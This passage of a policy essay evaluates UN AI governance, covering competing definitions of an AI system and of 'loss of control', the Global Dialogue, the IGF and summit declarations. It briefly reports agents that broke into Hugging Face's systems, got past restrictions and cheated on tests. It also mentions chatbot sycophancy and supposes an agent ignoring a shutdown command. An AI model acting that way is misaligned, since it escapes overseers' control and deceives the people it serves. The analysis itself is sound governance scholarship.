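A body can also make communication harder by introducing a new term. For years, researchers had used "ecosystem services" for the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water and pollination. IPBES replaced this with "nature's contributions to people". Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended the change in *Assessing nature's contributions to people* (2018), arguing that ecology and economics had come to dominate how the older term was used. The new term was meant to give more weight to culture and to the knowledge of indigenous peoples, many of whom do not think of a river as a provider of services.

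Many specialists objected. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, published an editorial giving five reasons his journal would have rejected the article. Critics said that research on ecosystem services already covered culture and local knowledge, and that a second term would confuse governments that had just learned the first. Braat had an obvious stake in the older term, but the worry about confusion was reasonable.

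Governments ended up using both terms. In the 2022 global biodiversity framework, they promised to maintain "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". The UN's 2021 standard for ecosystem accounting keeps "ecosystem services". IPBES got its term into a major agreement, and the term may have made some indigenous groups more willing to take part. But a statistician who wants to measure progress towards the framework's goals now has to work out how the two sets of categories match.

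The opposite problem arises when everyone accepts a term because it is vague. In 1992, governments agreed that they had "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment. Many developing countries took this to mean that rich countries owed more because they had caused most of the damage. The United States stated for the record that it accepted no such obligation and that rich countries should lead because of their wealth and technical ability. The phrase made agreement possible, but governments have argued about its meaning ever since.

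Experts can offer a precise definition, but they can't make negotiators use it. In 2022 the IPCC defined "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without measures that substantially reduce emissions, such as capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide. In 2023 governments called for a phase-down of "unabated coal power" without defining it. A country that captures half of the emissions from its coal plants can therefore claim to comply.

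This kind of vagueness can be worth accepting in a declaration if the alternative is no declaration, but it is useless in an incident report or a safety test, where people have to decide whether a particular case counts.

### What is an AI system?

The definition of an AI system is probably the most widely shared piece of vocabulary in the field. Yet a co-lead of one of the Geneva sessions complained in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that it is "as if we are regulating road safety" without "a shared basic definition of what a car is". The comparison is fair where the same passage mentions missing speed limits and crash tests.

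Most of the credit for this shared vocabulary belongs to the OECD. The US Congress used the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word in its National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The OECD revised the definition in 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, closely follow the newer version. As a result, American federal law and European law use different versions of the same definition.

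The UN Panel wrote another one. Salvaggio compared its wording with the earlier versions, and the main differences concern where a system's objectives come from and whether somebody designed it:

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
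| EU AI Act, 2024 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | "with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The Panel also says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", which none of the others do. Salvaggio objects that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from these definitions. The Panel's version describes a machine that learns from experience, but it mentions no company that chose the data, set the targets or decided to sell the result. Governments without their own AI experts may rely on this description, and Salvaggio fears that they will ask what AI does but forget to ask who made it do so.

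Salvaggio is right about the wording, but the OECD had a good reason to drop "human-defined". It explained in a memorandum on the 2023 revision that a system can pick up objectives nobody wrote down, though its development always traces back to a human. The older wording could have helped companies avoid responsibility. No human directed the individual steps of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a developer might have argued that a law limited to "human-defined objectives" did not apply.

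Laws also assign responsibility in other clauses. The EU's AI Act defines the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it, and gives duties to both. The Panel's wording did not keep responsibility off the agenda in Geneva, where the question of who is legally responsible for harm "took centre stage" on the second day, according to *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026).

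The criticism is stronger when applied to the rest of the July report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy". It could have written that companies trained chatbots on people's ratings, which tend to be higher for flattering answers. That would be more informative, because a regulator could see what a company might change. The Panel does write this way elsewhere, as when it says that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and lists the design choices that affect it. The report is inconsistent, so "erases", the word in Salvaggio's title, is too strong.

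By September the Panel was more careful. In its brief on the Hugging Face incident, it explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This largely meets Salvaggio's objection. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote the disclaimer but point out that the Panel did not stick to it. Later in the brief, the Panel says that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of other agents. Unlike "cheat", which is shorthand for breaking the rules of a test, "willingly" implies a motive, which observers can't confirm from behaviour alone.

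A more practical problem with the Panel's definition is that it seems to exclude systems that don't learn, such as a program that suggests diagnoses by reasoning from rules that doctors wrote. That program can count as AI under the EU's law, which includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The Panel qualified its description with "broadly speaking" and was not drafting a law, but it could have avoided the problem by quoting the OECD's definition and then explaining it in plain language.

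Some variety in definitions is reasonable. The Stockholm institute SIPRI, for example, needs a definition for its *SIPRI Yearbook* that suits weapons as well as chatbots. It uses a broad one of its own and notes that many others exist. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) offers American legislators a collection of definitions, with reasons for choosing one or another depending on the context. A law on deepfakes may well need a different scope from a law on automated hiring. But a panel that writes for every government has less reason to add a definition of its own.

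### What counts as loss of control?

In July the Panel used "loss of control" repeatedly without defining it. In September, according to its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave it a meaning: people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Others had already defined or used the phrase, and they did not all mean the same thing. The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face is a useful test of the differences:

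| Source | Meaning | Was the 2026 incident a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | No, because people stopped the agents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Arguably |
| California's law on frontier AI, September 2025 | No definition, but developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury | Not one that they would have to report, unless somebody was hurt |
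| UN Panel's brief, September 2026 | Humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" the system | Arguably, while the agents were getting past their restrictions |

The definition of loss of control used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is close to the EU's, which is a point in its favour. But it differs from the Safety Report's, although Bengio chairs both groups. Loss of control has not happened yet under the Safety Report's definition, but it may have happened last summer under the Panel's. The Panel seems unsure whether it did, because its web page calls the incident a warning about "one possible route" to loss of control, which suggests that the agents did not get that far.

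The trouble with "loss of control" probably goes back to the term's history. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, discusses separately how AI safety specialists, writers on existential risk and engineers of safety-critical systems understand the phrase. An engineer may say that a driver lost control of a car for two seconds, while a writer on existential risk usually means a permanent loss that affects everyone.

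The Panel could define grades of "loss of control". It might separate a brief loss that the developer can reverse, a longer one that does serious damage, and one that nobody can reverse. A minister who read about a loss of control would then know from its grade whether to call the developer or the head of government.

### Looking for uptake

The best evidence that a vocabulary has caught on is that people use it when something depends on the meaning. One could look for a term in laws, treaties, technical standards, governments' official statements and the forms on which companies report incidents. For each use, one would need to check whether the user got the term from this body and means the same thing by it.

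By these tests, the OECD's definition of an AI system has succeeded. The Panel's two definitions are five months and under three months old, and as of early December 2026 no law, treaty or technical standard appears to have adopted either, which is unsurprising because few legislatures work that fast. The clearest reuse of the Panel's description of AI is on an Indian website for people preparing for civil-service exams, where Onmanorama (2026) repeated it word for word two days after the report came out. Some future officials may therefore learn it.

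"Loss of control" has spread further, but little of that is due to the Panel. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities published in July, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, and it came out two months before the Panel defined the term. In October, National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon's *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026) discussed the Panel's warning in Arabic and English. The brief had therefore reached a public institution in a country with little part in developing AI, which is worth something, though an article is still far from a rule or a reporting form.

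A UN Security Council meeting on 23 September shows why the second check matters. Two days after the Panel published its definition, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Altman was talking about the fate of humanity, while the Panel had defined the failure to control a single system. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to set up new global structures. A search for the word "control" would find all three statements, but it would not show that they referred to the same danger.

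A common vocabulary would help most in incident reporting, where it is also furthest from complete. The OECD published a definition of an "AI incident" in 2024, covering harm that AI causes directly or indirectly. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower. At the Security Council, Bengio called for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman called for accurate ways to classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Evidently neither thought the existing definitions were adequate. One reason may be that most countries had no vote on the OECD's version.

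Even one organisation can struggle to apply its own terms. The OECD runs a public monitor that uses language models to sort news stories into "incidents" and "hazards". It defines hazards as events that could plausibly lead to harm. *UN Secretary-General Warns of Uncontrolled AI* (2026), an entry in the monitor, classifies a story about Guterres's warnings as a hazard, while noting that the story reports no specific event in which AI caused harm. If speeches count, the number of recorded hazards will rise whenever politicians talk more about AI, even if the systems become safer.

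At the report's launch, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the Panel had put AI's unequal benefits into "a shared scientific language for the first time", according to the United Nations. This claim was premature, partly because the Panel's own language is unsettled. It first defines the "AI divide" by who can use AI and who can't, then argues that access is only part of it. More importantly, a language becomes shared when other people use it, and nobody else could have done so on the day of publication.

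Counting documents will miss officials who use a term loosely, so an evaluator should also test officials, much as Budescu's team tested readers of the IPCC. The evaluator could describe ten cases, such as an agent that ignores a shutdown command for an hour, to officials from thirty countries and ask which are incidents and which are losses of control. If their answers agreed more closely after they read the Panel's next report, the Panel would have given them a common vocabulary. If they still disagreed on half the cases, the definitions would need work, even if people quoted them often.

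## How to judge a dialogue that takes no decisions

Readers can check the Panel's findings and definitions against the evidence. The Global Dialogue gives them much less to check, because governments meet for two days and adopt nothing, and the two Co-Chairs then write up what they heard. An evaluator could not tell a good year from a bad one by judging the Dialogue as a treaty negotiation, since it would always fail, or by asking only whether people had useful conversations, since some of the thousands of attendees always will.

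A meeting that takes no decisions can still affect decisions elsewhere. An official from Ghana may hear how Brazil handles complaints about automated welfare decisions and copy the procedure. Two regulators may discover that their reporting forms conflict and fix them. Evaluators should look for such effects in laws, budgets and the agendas of other bodies. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has held such meetings for twenty years, and its record shows that their effects can be hard to detect.

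### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF began as a compromise at the 2005 UN summit in Tunis. Many governments objected to the United States' special authority over ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, but the United States would not give it up. The summit left that authority in place and asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum where everyone could keep discussing such questions. The forum would have no oversight role and no power to bind anyone.

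Most of the dozen tasks in the IGF's mandate concern discussion, good practice and help for developing countries, but one allows it to make recommendations on emerging issues "where appropriate". The IGF has never had a procedure for adopting any. Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer who wrote a 2008 book about the IGF, argued that it was therefore neglecting part of its mandate. Its defenders usually answer that people speak more freely when nobody will turn their words into a negotiated text.

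In 2012 a UN working group asked the IGF to organise its meetings around specific policy questions and to record where participants agreed and disagreed. The IGF came to publish short "messages" from its meetings and to run groups that work between them. Better records evidently did not fix the lack of actionable outcomes, which Guterres's panel on digital cooperation still listed among the IGF's weaknesses in 2019, along with thin participation by governments and businesses from small and developing countries.

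The biggest claim for the IGF's influence concerns the dispute that led to its creation, which was about US authority over ICANN. The United States gave up that authority in 2016. The IGF had discussed the subject for ten years and may have kept some dissatisfied governments from walking away. But Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013 had greatly increased the pressure for change, and ICANN's own working groups designed the handover.

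In a smaller case that is easier to trace, the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà promoted a bill of rights for the internet at the first IGF meetings. In 2015, an Italian parliamentary commission in which he was the leading figure adopted a Declaration of Internet Rights. But he had already campaigned for the idea in Tunis before the IGF existed, and the declaration is not law. People have also set up well over a hundred national and regional forums on the IGF's model, which is good evidence that participants value the format but not that it changes policy.

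The best evidence against the IGF comes from 2014, when Brazil wanted an international statement of principles for governing the internet. It organised a separate meeting in São Paulo, NETmundial, where governments, companies and activists produced one in two days. A few governments, including Russia, refused to support the statement. Still, Brazil had gone outside the IGF to get it, even though the IGF brought together much the same people every year.

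In its advice to the Dialogue's organisers, the OECD credited the IGF and ICANN with combining broad participation with "meaningful, actionable outputs". ICANN is a poor comparison because, unlike the Dialogue, it makes policy, which covers domain names and is enforced through contracts. The OECD gave no example of such outputs from the IGF.

Governments renewed the IGF's mandate in 2010 and 2015, and the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025. They clearly think the IGF is worth keeping, but keeping it has been easy because it constrains nobody and has relied mainly on voluntary donations. Governments might renew the Global Dialogue in 2027 for the same reason, so renewal would be weak evidence of its influence.

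### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Accounts of its size differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also reports over 4,200, but from more than 170 countries. The UN's FAQ on the Dialogue now gives over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Two other large technology events took place in Geneva that week, so the figures may differ partly because the sources assigned attendees to the events differently.

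The number of countries attending matters more than the number of people. Geneva drew 163 delegations, so about 30 UN members did not attend. Even if all of these were among the 118 countries that were party to none of the main AI initiatives in 2024, nearly 90 of those 118 came. Attending a meeting counts for much less than being party to an agreement, but no earlier meeting on AI governance had included so many of these countries.

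Guterres opened the Dialogue by naming safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The Panel then presented its *Preliminary Report*. Governments gave statements, and smaller sessions covered four themes: opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. A government and a participant from outside government co-chaired each session. A closing session summarized the main messages from the two days.

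Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written consultation. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking makes sense if many of those that replied have little AI industry to regulate and worry more about being left without the technology.

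The United States took part, but at a low level. According to Tanner and colleagues, a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke at the meeting and stressed adoption and economic growth. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) refer first to the country's "absence" and then, more accurately, to its decision to stay outside or on the edge of the meeting.

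The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its risks and that countries build capacity and do not merely gain access.
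- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

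Most of this is hard to disagree with, since nobody in Geneva had argued that, for example, one company should govern AI alone. Part of the fourth area is circular, because the Co-Chairs say cooperation is needed "to identify areas of possible convergence". The condition in the first area is more substantive. A country that rents access to a foreign chatbot but has nobody who can test it would not meet that condition. The emphasis on children is also fairly specific.

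Calling the fourth area a convergence overstates the agreement, given that five months earlier the United States had called the UN's scientific panel on AI an overreach of the organisation's mandate. The Co-Chairs did admit, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what governments would have to settle.

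The Dialogue also has a list of more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments, companies and other groups. The UN stopped taking submissions on 23 June, two weeks before the meeting, so the discussions there did not produce the list, even though it looks like the meeting's most concrete result. Some sponsors may have acted sooner because the UN offered them publicity, while others probably listed projects they were already running. Before the next Dialogue, an evaluator could pick fifty entries at random, check how many sponsors had done what they promised, and ask when they had first planned to do it.

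Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues gave the Dialogue mixed reviews. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments from the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The organisers kept the speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell which of those who praised the process had been involved in it.

### What the statements left out

In an article on EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns looked for a shared understanding of the problem in governments' written statements, because they thought a dialogue should be more than "concurrent monologues". This approach is more revealing than counting participants.

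The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The paper concludes that countries are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights.

That conclusion is probably right, but the countries don't divide as neatly as the list suggests. Uruguay stressed human rights in its own statement, but as a member of the Group of 77 it also joined a statement that left them out, because a statement for 134 countries contains only what none of them will dispute. Japan signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2025, so its silence on the subject in Geneva can hardly mean that it opposes the idea, and mostly shows that it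 chose to use a short speech for other topics.

The Co-Chairs could therefore report convergence on human rights even though the statements diverged. Every UN member had already accepted human rights as a topic for the Dialogue when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, and a government can agree that officials must "consider" rights without accepting that any particular use of AI violates them. Governments start to disagree when somebody proposes banning a practice, such as using facial recognition to identify protesters.

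Ayalew and colleagues also found little common ground in general principles of governance. They thought the theme most likely to produce commitments was access to AI technology, together with the ability to set conditions on it. This seems a good prediction, because developing countries want the technology and both American and Chinese companies want to supply it. But for the same reason, an agreement on access would be little evidence that governments can agree on limits.

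Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object to treating access as the goal. They argue that the Dialogue assumed that more AI is good for development and gave too little attention to who profits from it and whether it works. The Co-Chairs' insistence on capacity as well as access only partly addresses this objection, because a country with excellent engineers may still buy a system that doesn't help its schools.

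### What people said would count as success

Before the Dialogue, its organisers asked in writing what outcomes would make it a success. They received 1,532 submissions on this and related questions. Asking was wise, because an evaluator can now compare the answers with what happened instead of inventing a standard afterwards.

The OECD wanted the Dialogue to build shared understanding. It hoped participants would agree on basic concepts, connect the Dialogue to existing work and base their discussions on evidence.

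The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of civil-society groups, asked for a permanent agenda item on human rights and gender equality. It also wanted the Dialogue to recommend "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit, and to give at least half the speaking time to people from outside government.

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, wanted ordinary people to take part in the Dialogue. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies proposed a "Citizens' Track", through which citizens' assemblies around the world would discuss the Dialogue's questions and report back in 2027. The first meeting would succeed if it produced a mandate to make public participation permanent.

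The US-based Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi had worked with a network of civil-society groups that made its own submissions. Its members wanted governments and companies to make commitments and accept some form of accountability for them. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows that participants at a meeting right after the Dialogue were still asking for concrete commitments, and for more openness about how the organisers had set the agenda.

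*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, set out the most ambitious plan. It called for governments to negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" over the first two Dialogues. The roadmap would have six annexes, including a common framework for testing advanced models, a declaration on trustworthy information, and a way for countries to recognise each other's rules. In Geneva, governments would only have had to agree on the roadmap's structure.

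| Who | Kind of success | What they asked for | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Understanding | Shared concepts and a discussion based on evidence | Partly met: the Panel presented its report, but the four areas of convergence define no terms |
| Global Digital Rights Coalition | Participation and commitments | A human rights item, half the speaking time, recommended red lines | Partly met: human rights was one of the four themes, but the four areas name no practice to prohibit |
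| Davies | Participation | A mandate for permanent public participation | Apparently not met: supporters of a Citizens' Track held sessions alongside the Dialogue |
| Global Network Initiative and partners | Participation and commitments | An open process, and commitments that outsiders can enforce | Mostly not met: the listed commitments are voluntary |
| Camelli and de Mooij | Commitments | Agreement on the outline of a negotiated roadmap | Not met |

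The Dialogue did best on participation. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. But people take part to influence something, and the UN has said only that the submissions "helped" to inform the agenda. The Global Digital Rights Coalition had asked the organisers to report which suggestions they used and which they did not. Doing this for all 1,532 submissions would be a lot of work, but they could do it for the twenty most common requests.

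Each respondent's idea of success also resembles its own work. The OECD publishes definitions, Connected by Data promotes public participation, and a centre for international cooperation wants governments to negotiate. This doesn't make their answers wrong, but with so many standards on offer, organisers can find one that they met. The UN has since said the first meeting aimed to build "a credible foundation" for later ones, but nobody can test whether it did until those meetings have happened.

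The case for the roadmap rests partly on Camelli and de Mooij's claim that cooperation on climate, migration and health advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives in a single framework. The ozone treaty, from a neighbouring field, is a counterexample. It began with a short list of chemicals and grew as governments learned what they could do. Governments were also unlikely to accept a roadmap with six annexes, because only months before it was proposed they had removed a negotiated declaration from the draft of resolution 79/325.

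The two authors were more realistic about the format. They warned against two days of scripted national statements and suggested that delegates use the freedom of not negotiating to ask questions and admit doubts. The thematic sessions were a step in this direction, but governments still read out dozens of prepared statements.

Aneja and Gupta think that dialogue itself is the problem, and that the UN should move towards obligations and enforcement because researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms. Their claim about documentation is persuasive for some harms, such as sexual deepfakes. But the General Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to enforce anything, and governments that rejected a declaration will not accept penalties. Aneja and Gupta also make a more modest and better suggestion, that the Dialogue could circulate practical tools, such as model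 contract clauses that a health ministry can use to make an AI supplier disclose its test results.

### Does a signed text predict action?

Many who were disappointed with Geneva wanted governments to sign something. Governments have done so repeatedly at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, so those summits offer some evidence on whether signing helps.

| Summit | Who signed | What followed |
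|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The Safety Report, and AI safety institutes in several countries |
| Seoul, May 2024 (company pledge) | 16 companies at first, later 20 | About a dozen had published plans for managing severe risks by spring 2025 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | A foundation for AI in the public interest, with $400 million in initial pledges |
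| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and knowledge |

The number of signatures is a poor guide to a dialogue's success. The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many as the Bletchley declaration, partly because its signatories agreed to less. The United States signed it even though the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the New Delhi summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

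Whether a particular government signed is also a weak measure of a dialogue's success. Britain refused to sign in Paris, saying that the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. But it kept running the Safety Report and testing advanced models, and so did more than most signatories. The United States signed at Bletchley, but after a change of president it reportedly declined to back the second Safety Report.

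The company pledge from Seoul has the clearest results. Each company promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how it would identify severe risks and what it would do if it could not control them. Anyone could check whether a company had done so. But the pledge accounts for only part of these results, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such plans before they signed. Similarly, Britain had announced its AI safety institute a week before the Bletchley summit.

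Governments keep most of the agreements they sign, but the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that this may be because they mostly agree to do what they were going to do anyway. Compliance can therefore be high even when an agreement has very little effect. To show that a text mattered, one would need to find a signatory that changed its plans.

A process can also produce results without appearing in a declaration. Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 asks AI companies to report on how they manage risks, using a form that the OECD helped design. The OECD counted 25 reports in the first round in 2025. When G7 leaders met in Évian in June 2026, they did not mention the process in their texts, according to Tanner and colleagues, although officials had updated the form a month before.

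Countries seem to have signed some recent agreements mainly to choose sides. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. By then Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories, including the EU. Several of the same participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, though it has some money and a planned pilot with Panama's ports and customs.

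With so few cases, any lesson is tentative, but action seems more likely to follow a text that specifies who will do what by when, and when outsiders can check whether it was done. The breadth of support matters much less. Even a summary that governments did not negotiate could contain such a promise, if a few of them announced it and the Co-Chairs recorded it.

### The common understandings due in 2027

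The Dialogue's next test is closer to a negotiation. The UN General Assembly wants governments to consult each other and reach "common understandings" on priority areas for governing AI in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

The July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution called for governments to negotiate a declaration "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", so AI companies could have endorsed it. The final version leaves this out. That is a loss, because the AI summit promises that are easiest to check came from companies.

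The resolution does not specify what form the common understandings should take, how governments will know they have agreed, or what happens if they fail to agree. UN consultations normally aim for consensus, which would let a few governments block a sentence. As de Mooij points out in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

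Child safety is the likeliest subject for an agreement. It stands out in the Co-Chairs' summary, Guterres announced a pledge on it in Geneva, and the G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online three weeks earlier. But the value of an agreement would depend on its wording. Compare three sentences that governments might accept:

- "We recognise the need to protect children from harm caused by AI."
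- "Companies should test how chatbots respond to talk of suicide before they offer them to children."
- "By September 2028, each government will publish the tests that it requires for chatbots offered to children."

The first only repeats the summary. The second is new and fairly precise, but it doesn't require anyone to act. The third gives each government a task and a deadline, though a government can still answer that it requires no tests. That answer would be embarrassing, and a body like this can apply little more pressure than that.

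An evaluator could begin by crossing out every sentence of the final text that governments had already accepted in the Global Digital Compact or resolution 79/325, or that repeats the Co-Chairs' summary. The remaining sentences are the most the consultations could have added. If none remain, the text shows only that governments still support what they had already agreed.

If governments fail to agree, the result may be no worse than if they repeat what they had already agreed. If the Co-Chairs published the proposals that governments rejected, with the reasons, the people conducting the September review would know where governments disagree. The IGF's reviewers asked for this kind of record in 2012. Diplomats often dislike it because a published objection is harder to withdraw, so the Co-Chairs might have to describe the positions without naming the countries.

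Bargaining over a text could also spoil the Dialogue itself. Delegates who expect to negotiate have less reason to admit that a policy at home has failed. The Co-Chairs could reduce this risk by holding the consultations separately, among the missions in New York, and keeping the two days in May for discussion. Online sessions and early drafts would help small missions, where one diplomat may cover AI and a dozen other subjects.

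The Panel will present its next annual report at the Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027. If governments finish the common understandings before then, they will have to rely on a report from the previous July and any briefs the Panel has issued since. The resolution sets no deadline except that the result should feed into the review, so the Co-Chairs could hold the last round of consultations in June or July. Governments would then have time to read the new report before deciding what they agree on.
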